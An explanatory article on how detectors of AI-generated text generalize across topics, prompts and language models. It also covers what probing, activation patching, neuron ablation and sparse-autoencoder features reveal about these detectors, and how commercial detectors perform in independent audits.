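How hard a new model is to detect evidently depends on the detector, since one had trouble with GPT-5.2 and the other with Gemini 3 Pro. The two detectors differ in both training set and type of classifier, so the training texts may not be the only cause. The random forest's low miss rates are also less impressive than they look, because it flagged 89% of all the COLING texts in the sample. This test included no human texts, so it could not measure how often the random forest wrongly flags them.

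SHAP gave very different explanations for the two collections. Part-of-speech diversity mattered most on PAN-CLEF, while the number of paragraphs and the gzip ratio mattered most on COLING. The gzip ratio is a text's compressed size divided by its original size, and it is lower for repetitive texts. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned patterns particular to each collection rather than signs of machine authorship.

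Paragraph counts support this view. The machine texts that the random forest correctly flagged and the human texts it wrongly flagged both had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it correctly classified had a median of 17. The detector therefore tended to mistake human texts written as one long paragraph for machine text.

But the published averages suggest another reason for the failures. Part-of-speech diversity is defined as the entropy of a text's part-of-speech labels, and its average for human texts is 2.3 on PAN-CLEF and 12.0 on COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 different labels, while taggers for English use a few dozen, so the two averages can't be the same measurement. If the transfer tests used these values, the PAN-trained detectors received values far outside their training range for their most important feature. The inconsistent calculation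 could then explain some of the fall and some of the difference between the SHAP results.

Results on a third collection, Ghostbuster, also complicate the conclusion. The PAN-trained SVM had an average F1 of only 64.0 on its essays, news and creative writing, but a combination of all four PAN-trained classifiers reached 94.6. At least some of what they learned from PAN-CLEF must have been useful elsewhere. Pudasaini and colleagues don't give separate results for the other three classifiers, so one of them may account for most of the improvement.

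### Networks on unfamiliar topics

These results can't simply be applied to neural detectors, which aren't limited to 30 measurements. A network may find better signs of authorship, but it can also learn shortcuts that nobody thought to measure. It may also lack some of the information behind those measurements. For example, some tokenizers turn line breaks into ordinary spaces, so a network that uses one can't count paragraphs.

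Neural detectors often lose accuracy on new collections, as Gemma-2-2B did in the COLING contest. Their scores can fall even between two datasets from the same contest. A neural detector by Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025) had a mean score of 99.95% on PAN's validation set and 92.4% on the hidden test set. A large fall isn't inevitable, since the contest's winner scored 98.9% on the hidden set.

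For *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) collected human-written scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions, and had seven language models write counterparts using six kinds of prompt. They fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, XLM-RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on each combination of topic, language model and prompt.

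Before training the detectors, Xia and colleagues removed headings, bullet points, asterisks and openings such as "Certainly!" so that the detectors couldn't use them. The detectors were almost perfect on texts like those in their training sets. But detectors trained on abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50%. Those trained on reviews or answers did better.

The detectors had learned differences between human-written and machine-generated abstracts that didn't hold for news articles. News can't have been intrinsically hard to classify, because detectors trained on it were almost perfect. The removed formatting can't have caused the fall in performance either.

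Xia and colleagues tested whether detectors' accuracy was correlated with shifts in 80 linguistic features. To calculate the shift for each feature, they took the difference between human and machine texts in the training set and subtracted the same difference in the test set. For example, if people used five more passive verbs per 1,000 words than machines in the training set, but only one more in the test set, the shift would be 4.

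Across topics, accuracy correlated most strongly with passive verbs, at about 0.3, which accounts for only 9% of its variation. No feature remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 80 of them. The clearest results came from transfer between language models, where accuracy correlated with shifts in the past tense for DeBERTa (0.42) and with the pronoun "it" for XLM-RoBERTa (0.39), so networks trained on the same texts apparently relied on partly different cues.

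The method could also miss real causes. A shift of 4 in one direction becomes −4 when the training and test sets are swapped. If accuracy falls equally both ways, the two results cancel out and the correlation is zero, even if the feature caused both falls. Weak correlations therefore don't prove that the features were unimportant. Xia and colleagues say that establishing causes would require experiments that change a feature directly.

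In the COLING contest, training on student essays did not make the organizers' RoBERTa detector reliable on essays from English-language exams. It was only 63.4% accurate on those essays, compared with 92.2% on peer reviews in the test set. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because native speakers wrote the training essays, while the exam candidates were learning English.

The contest's winning detector reached 89.9% on the exam essays. It was trained on the same data, but part of its network also had to identify each text's topic. The essays could therefore be classified accurately, and the detector's design mattered as well as its training texts. But the detector was only 48% accurate on a mixed set of emails, speeches and edited texts, where flagging every text as machine-generated would have given 83%.

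### Networks and newer language models

A change of language model can cause similar failures even when the topics stay the same. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, trained a separate RoBERTa detector for each of four OpenAI models. The texts were scientific writing, news and stories. David standardized the spacing and special characters, and removed standard opening phrases, to block formatting shortcuts. The table shows the share of machine texts caught at a false positive rate of 1%, averaged over ten training runs:

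| Detector's training texts | Caught from GPT-3.5 | Caught from GPT-4o | Caught from GPT-4.1 | Caught from o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

A detector trained on GPT-3.5 caught 97% of GPT-3.5's texts but only 22% of o4-mini's. One trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5's texts. Detectors usually transferred best between neighboring model generations.

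The advantage of training on newer models wasn't due to more data, since David had about 4,000 labelled texts per topic for GPT-3.5 and only 800 for o4-mini. The pattern reversed for two Anthropic models. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of texts from the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of texts from Claude 3 Opus.

Newer models' texts can also be harder to detect for a detector that hasn't been trained on similar texts. At the same false positive rate, the zero-shot detector Binoculars caught 62% of GPT-3.5's scientific texts and none of GPT-4o's. RoBERTa detectors trained on each model's texts caught 99% and 100%, respectively. A claim that one model's texts are harder to detect should therefore name the detector.

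A detector trained on GPT-3.5 texts may fail on o4-mini texts because it learned a shortcut from the way somebody assembled the dataset, or because it learned a pattern that is common in GPT-3.5's writing but not in o4-mini's. Such a pattern would be evidence that GPT-3.5 wrote a text, but not a general sign of machine authorship. Transfer tests alone can't distinguish the two cases. A developer would have to collect more GPT-3.5 texts by a different procedure and check whether the cue still appeared.

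### Which training texts transfer best

In 2023, Pu and colleagues got more encouraging results with detectors trained on passages of about 120 tokens from 13 language models, ranging from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Detectors trained on text from a medium-sized model generally worked on text from a larger one in the same family. On news, a detector trained on GPT-3's texts was only 3.6 percentage points less accurate at detecting GPT-4's texts than one trained on GPT-4's. Detectors trained on larger models worked somewhat less well on medium-sized ones.

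No single detector worked on all 13 models, so Pu and colleagues tried two ways of covering them all. Having separate detectors vote on each news text gave an average accuracy of 81.1%, while training one detector on a mixture of texts from all the models gave 88.0%. Leaving out the largest versions, including GPT-4, made almost no difference to the average.

The detector did much worse when its training data left out both GPT-3 and GPT-4. Its accuracy on GPT-4's news texts fell to 42.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Since half of the test texts were human, the detector flagged human articles more often than GPT-4's, by about 15 percentage points. Training on text from many language models was not enough when none was closely related to the one being tested.

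David's results suggest that training on text from more than one developer's models may weaken detection at very strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, DeBERTa detectors trained on OpenAI models caught an average of 72.9% of GPT-4o's texts, while those trained on both OpenAI and Anthropic models caught 38.0%. But each average comes from three training runs, which ranged from 57.9% to 95.4% in the first case and from 7.7% to 90.0% in the second, so the difference may be due to chance. David tested these detectors only on language models from their training mixtures, so the results don't show how well the detectors would handle an unfamiliar model.

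Changing the prompt can also lower a detector's accuracy. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, detectors did worst when either the training texts or the test texts, but not both, came from prompts that included three human-written examples to imitate. Accuracy was then between 80% and 89%, even though the topic and language model stayed the same.

The evidence best supports training a detector on a mixture of texts that covers its intended topics, several ways of prompting, and recent models from each important family. Adding more texts without that variety is a poor substitute. Abstracts would be bad training data for a news detector, for example, and a large collection of GPT-3.5 texts would do little to help a detector recognize text from o4-mini.

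### When formatting is a fair cue

Some language models format text differently from most people, so formatting can be useful evidence for a detector. Suppose bold headings appear in 60% of a chatbot's answers and 5% of people's. A heading is then 12 times as common in the chatbot's answers. This difference comes from the writers, whereas the asterisks in the earlier example came from the software that collected the texts.

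Headings are a fair cue only if chatbots also use them more often than people do in the texts the detector will check. If a course requires headings in lab reports, almost every student will include them, and a heading will be weak evidence of authorship. If the submission system removes formatting, every text will lack headings. The detector will still treat their absence as evidence of a human author, because 95% of people's answers lacked them in training, compared with 40% of the chatbot's. It will therefore miss more machine-generated texts because the system removed their headings.

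Pudasaini and colleagues call paragraph count a formatting artifact, but human texts had more paragraphs on average in all three of their collections. The averages work out to 27 paragraphs per 1,000 words for human texts and 16 for machine texts in COLING, 38 and 31 in PAN-CLEF, and 21 and 19 in Ghostbuster. People may really tend to write shorter paragraphs than models do, but the averages vary so much between collections that a cut-off from one could fail on another. For example, machine texts in PAN-CLEF have more paragraphs per 1,000 words than human texts in COLING.

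Xia and colleagues removed all formatting before training, which forces a detector to rely on the wording but discards evidence that might be valid. A developer who keeps the formatting can test each detector on the same texts with and without it, and report both error rates. Even a reliable formatting cue may reflect something other than authorship. Asterisks in an essay could mean that a chatbot wrote it, or that the student wrote every sentence and asked a chatbot to add the headings.

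## Experiments inside the network

A transfer test can show that a detector learned something that doesn't carry over to new texts, but it can't show where in the network that knowledge is. Researchers who can run the network themselves can also study its *activations*, the numbers that each layer calculates. They can check what information the activations contain, change them and see how the score changes, or convert them into features that are easier to describe in words.

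*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, separates methods that only describe activations from methods that intervene on them. Describing activations can show that some information is present in the network, but researchers have to change that information to learn whether it affects the score. Both methods need access to the network's internals, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial detectors.

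### What a probe can find

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. To find out whether a detector's tenth layer encodes the topic of a text, for example, they could run a few hundred texts through the network, save the vectors from that layer, and train a logistic regression to predict the topic from them. If the probe predicts the topic well on new texts, the vectors contain information about the topic that a weighted sum of their entries can extract.

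A probe can also serve as a detector. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, built one on the language model Llama-3-8B, which they did not fine-tune for detection. They took the last token's vector at each layer and reduced its 4,096 entries to 100 numbers that capture most of the variation between texts. They trained a separate logistic regression for each layer and averaged the scores.

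Quaremba and colleagues tested the probe on topics, languages, language models and writing tasks that were missing from its training set. Its AUROC averaged 0.93 over the 16 tests, compared with 0.84 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. On familiar kinds of text, the probe came close to its best performance with 10 to 100 labelled examples. However, the probe used Llama-3-8B, which is far larger than the RoBERTa model, and each detector had only 1,500 training texts, which is few for fine-tuning. The results therefore don't show that a probe would beat fine-tuning on the same large model.

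Probes with curved boundaries did worse than linear ones, so the difference between human and machine text seems to lie mostly along one direction in Llama's activations. Probes trained on different datasets also found similar directions, which helps explain why they transferred well. But Quaremba and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the direction to be universal or to have a causal role, and the direction is also just a list of unlabeled weights.

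*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns more generally that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the network uses the information. A detector's activations might contain an essay's topic only because the language model it was built from used topics to predict words. The topic could then be easy to read from the activations and still have no effect on the detector's score.

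### Pangram's map of its own model

In June 2026, Pangram published an interactive map of the activations in its detector Pangram 3.3.2. Introducing the map in *Pangram Space*, Masrour (2026) wrote that networks like Pangram's are often "black boxes". The map shows 5,000 documents as dots, half written by people and half by language models. Each dot represents a vector of 5,120 numbers, which a program reduced to two. Visitors can watch the human and machine dots move apart from layer to layer.

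These flat maps distort distances, so Masrour and colleagues also trained probes. They used 400 documents to train each human-or-machine probe and 100 to test it. Accuracy was 83% after the second layer and reached 100% at layer 24. A perfect result on 100 documents is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the documents came from the same sources as Pangram's training data.

Another probe identified which of six families of language models had written a machine text with up to 91% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. This surprised the company because Pangram 3.3.2's training labels didn't include the model that wrote each text. The same information was harder to extract from the later layers of Pangram 3.2. Version 3.1 encoded the families more clearly than version 3.2, but version 3.2 was better at telling human from machine text in the company's internal tests.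 A detector can evidently improve while encoding less about the model family, so finding that information in version 3.3.2 doesn't show that it affects the verdict.

The results for humanizers, programs that disguise machine text, show a similar gap between what a network encodes and what it uses. A probe could sort texts into human, machine and humanized with 98% accuracy, although some of the humanized texts are hard for Pangram to detect. Masrour and colleagues suspect that the network represents humanized text as a separate category but partly loses the distinction when it reduces that representation to one score. They did not study the detector's final step, so they could not test this directly.

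### Swapping numbers between texts

*Activation patching* tests whether part of a network's activity matters by replacing it with activity from another text. In the earlier example of a classification layer, the machine text's vector had the entries 2, −1 and 0.5, which gave a logit of 4.6 and a score of 0.99. Suppose a human text's vector has −2 as its first entry. If we copy only that number into the machine text's vector, the logit becomes −3 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6 = −1.4 and the score falls to 0.20, which shows that the first entry matters for this verdict.

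In September 2026, Blicharz and Grunwald tried this on a much larger scale in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*. They used pretrained BERT without training it to detect machine-generated text. They took a 768-entry vector from each of its 12 layers, which gave 9,216 numbers per text. For each of six language models, they collected 7,500 texts from RAID, half of them written by humans.

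The researchers first trained a probe 15 times on different parts of the data, using an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero. Depending on the language model, between 45 and 62 of the 9,216 numbers received a nonzero weight in at least 12 of the 15 runs. New probes limited to these numbers were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes that used all 9,216.

For the swaps, Blicharz and Grunwald held fixed a probe that used all 9,216 numbers. They then took human texts and replaced the numbers selected in that run (between 53 and 92) with those from machine texts of the same genre. In a separate test, they replaced the selected numbers with their averages, which removes the information without adding any from another text.

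| Language model | Human texts that flipped to "machine" after swapping selected numbers | After swapping as many random numbers | Accuracy lost when averages replaced the selected numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 points |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 points |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 points |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 points |
| Llama 2 | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 points |
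| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 points |

Swapping the selected numbers flipped 10 to 16 times as many verdicts as swapping random ones, but even for Cohere, about 92% of verdicts stayed the same. Swaps in the other direction, from human texts into machine texts, flipped 0.65% to 5.74% of verdicts. Blicharz and Grunwald's claim that the selected numbers are sufficient to drive the probe's machine verdicts seems too strong, because swapping a sufficient set would flip most verdicts.

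The two findings are consistent if many of the numbers carry the same information. Suppose 100 numbers all rise and fall together, and a score averages them. A new probe could do almost as well with any ten of them, but changing any ten would barely affect the score, because it uses all 100. A short list of important numbers is then only one of many equally good lists, and a probe's success with it doesn't show that the original classifier depends on it.

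The experiment also tests the probe more than it tests BERT. In a running network, changing a number in the third layer would also change every later layer. The experiment instead made its swaps in saved activations that went straight to the probe, so BERT never processed the altered numbers. The effect of each swap follows from the probe's weights by simple arithmetic, as in the example with three entries. A fine-tuned, deployed detector might respond quite differently.

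The selected numbers are also hard to describe. Blicharz and Grunwald compared the most heavily weighted ones with four simple text statistics. The strongest correlations were only moderate, and their direction changed from one language model to another.

### Switching off misleading neurons

Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, intervened in a detector that they had made by fine-tuning a BERT model. They examined 3,072 neurons in the middle of each of its 12 layers to find "confounding neurons", which respond to the topic of a text and mislead the detector when the topic changes.

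In their main experiment, the detector learned from student essays on two topics, car-free cities and distance learning. The search for confounding neurons had four steps:

1. Find words that are typical of each topic, separately for human and machine essays.
2. Use the attribution method Integrated Gradients to score how strongly each neuron responds to those words.
3. Keep the neurons that score highly in both human and machine essays, since these presumably track the topic and not the author.
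4. Set the activity of those neurons to zero whenever the detector runs, without retraining it.

Switching off as few as 20 neurons, about 0.05% of the total, raised accuracy by up to 6.9 percentage points on texts unlike the training essays, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The rest of the network was unchanged, so the selected neurons must have contributed to some of the detector's mistakes. A probe or an ordinary transfer test could not have shown this.

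The gains may be smaller in practice, because a developer would have to choose how many neurons to switch off before seeing the new texts. Borile and Abrate measured accuracy on those texts as they switched off between 1 and 50 neurons. When they scored neurons differently, they got similar gains by switching off about 30% of them, around 11,000. It is therefore uncertain whether the 20 neurons had a special role or the detector had far more neurons than it needed.

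Switching off neurons can also lower the detector's accuracy. Borile and Abrate had a program sort the essays into topics, and some of these "topics" contained almost only human or almost only machine essays. Neurons that responded to the typical words of such a topic probably also helped the detector recognize authorship. Borile and Abrate report that their method lowered accuracy in such cases, and the largest loss in that experiment was 5.2 points.

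### Splitting activity into sparse features

Single neurons are hard to label because the same one often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has entries in its vectors, so the features have to overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network meant to separate them. It rewrites each vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

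An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the original vector *x* into a list of feature activities *h*, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the vector:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here, σ is a function that typically sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The loss combines two goals:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one, so it penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activities, multiplied by a constant λ that the developer chooses. It penalizes activity and so favors fewer active features.

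Suppose four features with activities of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 rebuild a vector perfectly, while a single feature with an activity of 3 leaves a squared error of 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 for the four features and 0.7 for the single one, so training favors the four. If λ is 0.3, the losses are 1.5 and 1.3, so training favors the single feature despite its error.

The loss does not require a feature to match an idea that people have a word for. Somebody has to read the texts that activate each feature and write a description, which may be wrong.

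Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues applied ready-made autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They added up each feature's activity over all the tokens in a text and trained an XGBoost classifier on the totals, using the COLING training set. Features from layer 16 worked best and outperformed Gemma's original activations. Longer texts get higher totals, however, so the classifier could have learned something about length.

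A few features could individually separate human from machine text across many topics, though they did worse than guessing on text from some older language models. To interpret the features, Kuznetsov and colleagues read texts that activated them strongly. They also used *steering*, turning up one feature while Gemma was writing and having GPT-4o describe how the output changed. They concluded that feature 3608 represents excessive complexity and feature 4645 assertive claims.

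Neuronpedia, a public catalog of such features, describes the same two quite differently, linking feature 3608 to mathematical expressions and feature 4645 to keywords about diabetes. Kuznetsov and colleagues consider these descriptions too narrow. They may be right, but steering can't settle the question, because it shows what Gemma generates when a feature is turned up, and explaining a detector requires knowing what input text activates the feature. A student could hardly respond to a flag if it were attributed to an assertive tone under one description and to the subject of diabetes under another.

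### A detector rebuilt from described features

In October 2026, Dugan and colleagues published a method that scores each description and discards features whose descriptions work poorly. It builds a new classifier from an existing network in five steps:

1. **Fine-tune.** They train Gemma-2-2B to separate human from machine text. This is the same neural detector that they compared with gram2vec.
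2. **Train autoencoders.** They take ready-made sparse autoencoders for four of Gemma's layers, each with 16,384 features, and train them further on the detector's activations.
3. **Describe the features.** For each feature, a Gemini model sees ten snippets of text with different levels of activity, in which the most active words are marked. It then writes a description of at most 20 words.
4. **Discard poorly described features.** The Gemini model sees only the description and 50 snippets, and guesses how active the feature is in each one. A feature stays only if the rank correlation between the guesses and the true levels is above 0.7, where 1 would be perfect.
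5. **Fit a sparse classifier.** For each text, they record the highest activity that each remaining feature reaches on any token. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty learns to predict the label from these values.

They also skipped the first step and built classifiers on the base model, Gemma as it came from pretraining. One used the ready-made autoencoders, and another used autoencoders they trained further on the base model's activations for the COLING texts.

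The table compares these classifiers with the neural detector. Each cell gives the F1 score, followed by the share of machine texts caught at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Test texts | Neural detector | Classifier built on the detector | Classifier built on the base model, further-trained autoencoders | Classifier built on the base model, ready-made autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLING development set | 98.0 (98.9%) | 96.8 (96.7%) | 91.0 (81.4%) | 89.4 (75.5%) |
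| COLING dev-test set | 86.8 (77.9%) | 84.8 (67.9%) | 94.2 (92.3%) | 88.6 (80.5%) |
| COLING test set | 75.2 (53.2%) | 75.4 (49.1%) | 92.2 (89.2%) | 80.9 (61.3%) |
| RAID, without attacks | 89.3 (74.9%) | 93.2 (64.5%) | 91.7 (84.4%) | 89.8 (78.6%) |

The classifier built on the neural detector lost little or no F1 relative to the detector, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught fewer machine texts in all four tests. On the development set, it missed 3.3% of them, three times as many as the detector. On RAID, its detection rate was 10 percentage points lower, even though its F1 was almost four points higher. F1 depends on where the threshold is set, so the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate matters more to anyone who wants to limit false accusations.

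The classifier built on the base model with further-trained autoencoders did much worse than the neural detector on the development set, whose texts resemble the training data. But on the COLING test set, its F1 was 17 points higher, and it caught 89.2% of machine texts, compared with the detector's 53.2%. Dugan and colleagues suggest, following Quaremba and colleagues, that pretraining gives a language model features that separate human from machine writing. Fine-tuning may replace some of these general features with details of the training set, though this experiment doesn't test that explanation.

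Discarding poorly described features left F1 on the COLING test set unchanged at 92.2 for the base-model classifier that used further-trained autoencoders. For the other base-model classifier, which used ready-made autoencoders, F1 fell from 88.9 to 80.9, so part of its success had depended on features that the Gemini model couldn't describe well.

### A replacement, not an explanation

These classifiers come closer than any other method so far to giving readable reasons without losing accuracy. But those reasons explain the new classifiers' decisions, and may not explain the original detector's.

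The classifier built on the base model can't explain the fine-tuned detector's decisions, because it doesn't use that detector. At the thresholds in the table, one catches 89.2% of the machine texts in the COLING test set and the other catches 53.2%, so they must classify at least 36% of those texts differently. If the detector flagged an essay, the new classifier might not flag it, or might flag it for different reasons.

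The classifier built on the detector is a more plausible guide to the detector's decisions, since its features come from the detector's own activations. But the logistic regression learns from the true labels, not the detector's scores, so its training doesn't require it to imitate the detector. It has its own weights and can't use the discarded features. It also works with an imperfect copy of the activations, because the autoencoders fail to reproduce between 3% and 5% of their variation. The classifier and the detector could therefore reach similar F1 scores for different reasons.

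If a school wants reasons for its decisions, it could use the readable classifier instead of the neural detector. The reasons would then be about the model that made the decision, as Rudin recommends. The readable classifier would also be more accurate on the COLING test set, but on texts like those in the training set, it would catch 81.4% of machine texts, compared with the neural detector's 98.9%.

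Dugan and colleagues break down the score that a base-model classifier trained on reviews gave to a peer review by GPT-4o. Signs of machine writing added 2.22 to the logit, signs of human writing subtracted 0.18, and a constant subtracted 0.51, giving a score of 82%. The largest single contribution, 0.27, came from a feature for "innovative" and related words. The next six largest included contributions from features for phrases that predict influence on other researchers and for the word "particularly". Another 15 smaller features together added 0.88.

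This explanation is complete because the contributions add up to the logit, apart from rounding, but it is long. On average, about 42 features contribute to the score of a COLING text in the classifier built on the detector, and about 101 in the more accurate base-model classifier. A teacher could read the top few but would have to trust the rest. A neural network computes each feature's activity, so a reader can follow the final addition but not the calculation behind each number, and the quality of the explanation depends on how good the feature descriptions are.

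### Do the descriptions predict the score?

If a feature's description and its contribution are both correct, removing the described feature from a text should change the logit by about that contribution. Dugan and colleagues tested this on 500 human and 500 machine texts from COLING, and on the same numbers of human and machine peer reviews. For each text, they picked up to 50 active features and had the Gemini model rewrite the text once per feature, changing only what that feature's description mentioned. They compared each feature's average contribution with the average change in the logit.

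The rank correlation between the two was 0.36 to 0.62 on COLING and 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews, depending on the classifier and on whether the results included poorly described features. Without those features, the logit moved in the predicted direction for 60% to 81% of features on COLING and 89% to 99% on peer reviews. The descriptions are informative about these classifiers, and they are much more reliable for peer reviews than for general text.

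A rank correlation shows whether features with larger contributions tend to have larger effects, but not whether the predicted sizes are right. In the classifier built on the detector, one feature supposedly responded to capitalized words at the start of sentences and to proper nouns. Its average contribution to COLING texts was 0.23, but rewriting the texts to remove the feature lowered the logit by 1.60. It is hard to remove capital letters from a text without changing much else, so the rewrite probably affected many other features too. The effects are also averages over many texts, so they don't show what affected the score of a single essay, which is what a student would want to know.

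In a related test, Dugan and colleagues found that rewriting guided by the listed features changed the classifiers' decisions more often than general rewriting did. This suggests that the lists cover much of the evidence these classifiers use.

The descriptions are often too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the collection, the description will probably mention only "Tom". It will still get a perfect score, because the test snippets come from the same collection. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of the descriptions into exact search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

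The feature that contributes most to a verdict can have a wrong description. In one of their examples, a base-model classifier gave a medical answer by Llama 3 a score of 89%. Most of the evidence, 2.10 points, came from a feature described as stock phrases that AI models use when they decline personal questions. Without those points, the score would have been about 51%. But the answer contained no refusal, and the feature had responded mainly to "Please note that", near the end. Someone who trusted the description would find no refusal and might conclude that the verdict was baseless, even though "Please note that" could be a reasonable sign of machine writing.

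### What the audit of peer reviews found

The same method can help developers find suspicious patterns in a dataset. To find out why the peer reviews were so easy to classify, Dugan and colleagues looked at the features with the most influence on classifiers built from detectors trained on those reviews. The table shows how many reviews contained some of them:

| Description of the feature | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
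|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" to express an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| A closing parenthesis followed by a period | 45,779 | 30 |

The words "I" and "seem" plausibly reflect how people review papers, since reviewers give personal opinions and hedge them. The punctuation cues look more like shortcuts, since they are common in one group of reviews and almost absent from the other.

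Dugan and colleagues want developers to decide case by case whether to remove a formatting cue, since some cues may be fair evidence of authorship. A readable classifier makes this possible. The colon feature, for example, changed the logit by 0.67 on average, which roughly doubles the odds that the classifier labels a text as machine-generated. A developer who considers the feature unfair can remove it, retrain the logistic regression, and measure the loss in accuracy.

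Even this description, which had a test score of 0.86, needs checking. It mentions double colons, but the listed examples, such as the bold heading "Significance:", have only one colon. A developer who searched the reviews for two colons in a row could miss the pattern entirely.

The counts are good evidence about the dataset, and the feature's weight shows how the new classifier uses the headings. Neither shows how much the fine-tuned Gemma detector relied on them. To find out, a developer would have to remove the headings from the reviews and run the Gemma detector again.

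## Detectors in use

Teachers, editors and prize juries who use a commercial detector paste in a text, get a score and have to decide how far to trust it. Most of them can't study the network's activations, and nobody can give them the actual reasons for the score, so they depend on measurements of how often the detector is wrong.

### Independent audits

OpenAI released a free classifier for machine-generated text in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 26% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The 26% is the true positive rate, though some papers call it the accuracy. On equal numbers of human and machine texts, the accuracy would have been 58.5%, the average of the 26% of machine texts and the 91% of human texts it classified correctly.

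Later detectors do far better. For an August 2025 BFI working paper, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas collected 1,992 passages in six genres, including news, novels, consumer reviews and résumés. They matched human texts with texts by four language models, then tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open-source RoBERTa detector. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. It also did well on passages under 50 words and on text disguised with the humanizer StealthGPT, while OriginalityAI and GPTZero performed worse on both. Jabarian and Imas considered RoBERTa unsuitable for high-stakes use.

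They also proposed that an institution choose a detector by setting a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, and comparing how much machine text each detector catches within that limit. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught machine text reliably.

Jabarian and Imas adjusted the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new texts. The sample is also small enough that a detector could flag none of the 1,992 human passages and still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15%. This is because a detector with a true false positive rate of *r* has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of flagging none of *n* human texts, which is about 5% when *r* is 3 ÷ n.

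In June 2026, researchers from the Free University of Brussels published a test of four detectors in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity*. They used 160 academic papers in four groups of 40. The human papers were graduate theses from before ChatGPT, and GPT-4o's Deep Research mode wrote the machine papers. The other two groups combined human sections with sections by GPT-4o, and in one of them a further prompt made the machine sections sound more like a student. The table shows the average share of each paper that the detectors attributed to AI:

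| Papers | True share | Pangram | Turnitin | Copyleaks | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Mixed | 46.3% | 45.5% | 33.9% | 23.2% | 21.9% |
| Mixed and disguised | 44.8% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Machine | 100% | 85.7% | 0% | 14.0% | 14.3% |

Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a number when its score is above 0% but below 20%, and its averages exclude those papers. It gave 19 of the 40 fully machine-written papers an asterisk and the other 21 a score of zero, so it missed them all. Copyleaks and GPTZero also detected less AI text in these papers than in the mixed ones. The researchers suggest that this is because Deep Research, which wrote the fully machine-written papers, was more advanced than the GPT-4o model used for the mixed ones. That would fit the transfer tests on newer language models.

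NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that Pangram correctly identified the use of AI in 37 of the 40 mixed papers. "Correctly" seems to mean that the score fell between 32.1% and 63.1%, the lowest and highest true shares of AI text in that group. By that standard, a program that always answered 46% would have been right about all 40. But Pangram's lowest score for a mixed paper was 31%, so it found a substantial amount of AI text in every one.

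When the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin's detector, it flagged none of the fully human ones but gave wrong percentages for those that mixed human and machine text. Luckhurst's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* reports Turnitin's reply that it withholds scores under 20% and tests to keep false positives below 1%, and that it accepts missing some machine text as a result.

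### How many flags are right

A teacher with a flagged essay wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This depends on the detector's two error rates and on the share of machine texts, π, among those it checks:

share of flags that are right = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many of the texts it checks are machine-generated. Suppose a university checks 10,000 texts with a detector that catches 95% of machine texts (its true positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly flags 1% of human ones (its false positive rate, or FPR). If 10% of the texts are machine-generated, the detector catches 950 of the 1,000 machine texts and flags 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are machine-generated, it catches 95 of 100 and wrongly flags 99 of 9,900, so 49% of its flags are correct.

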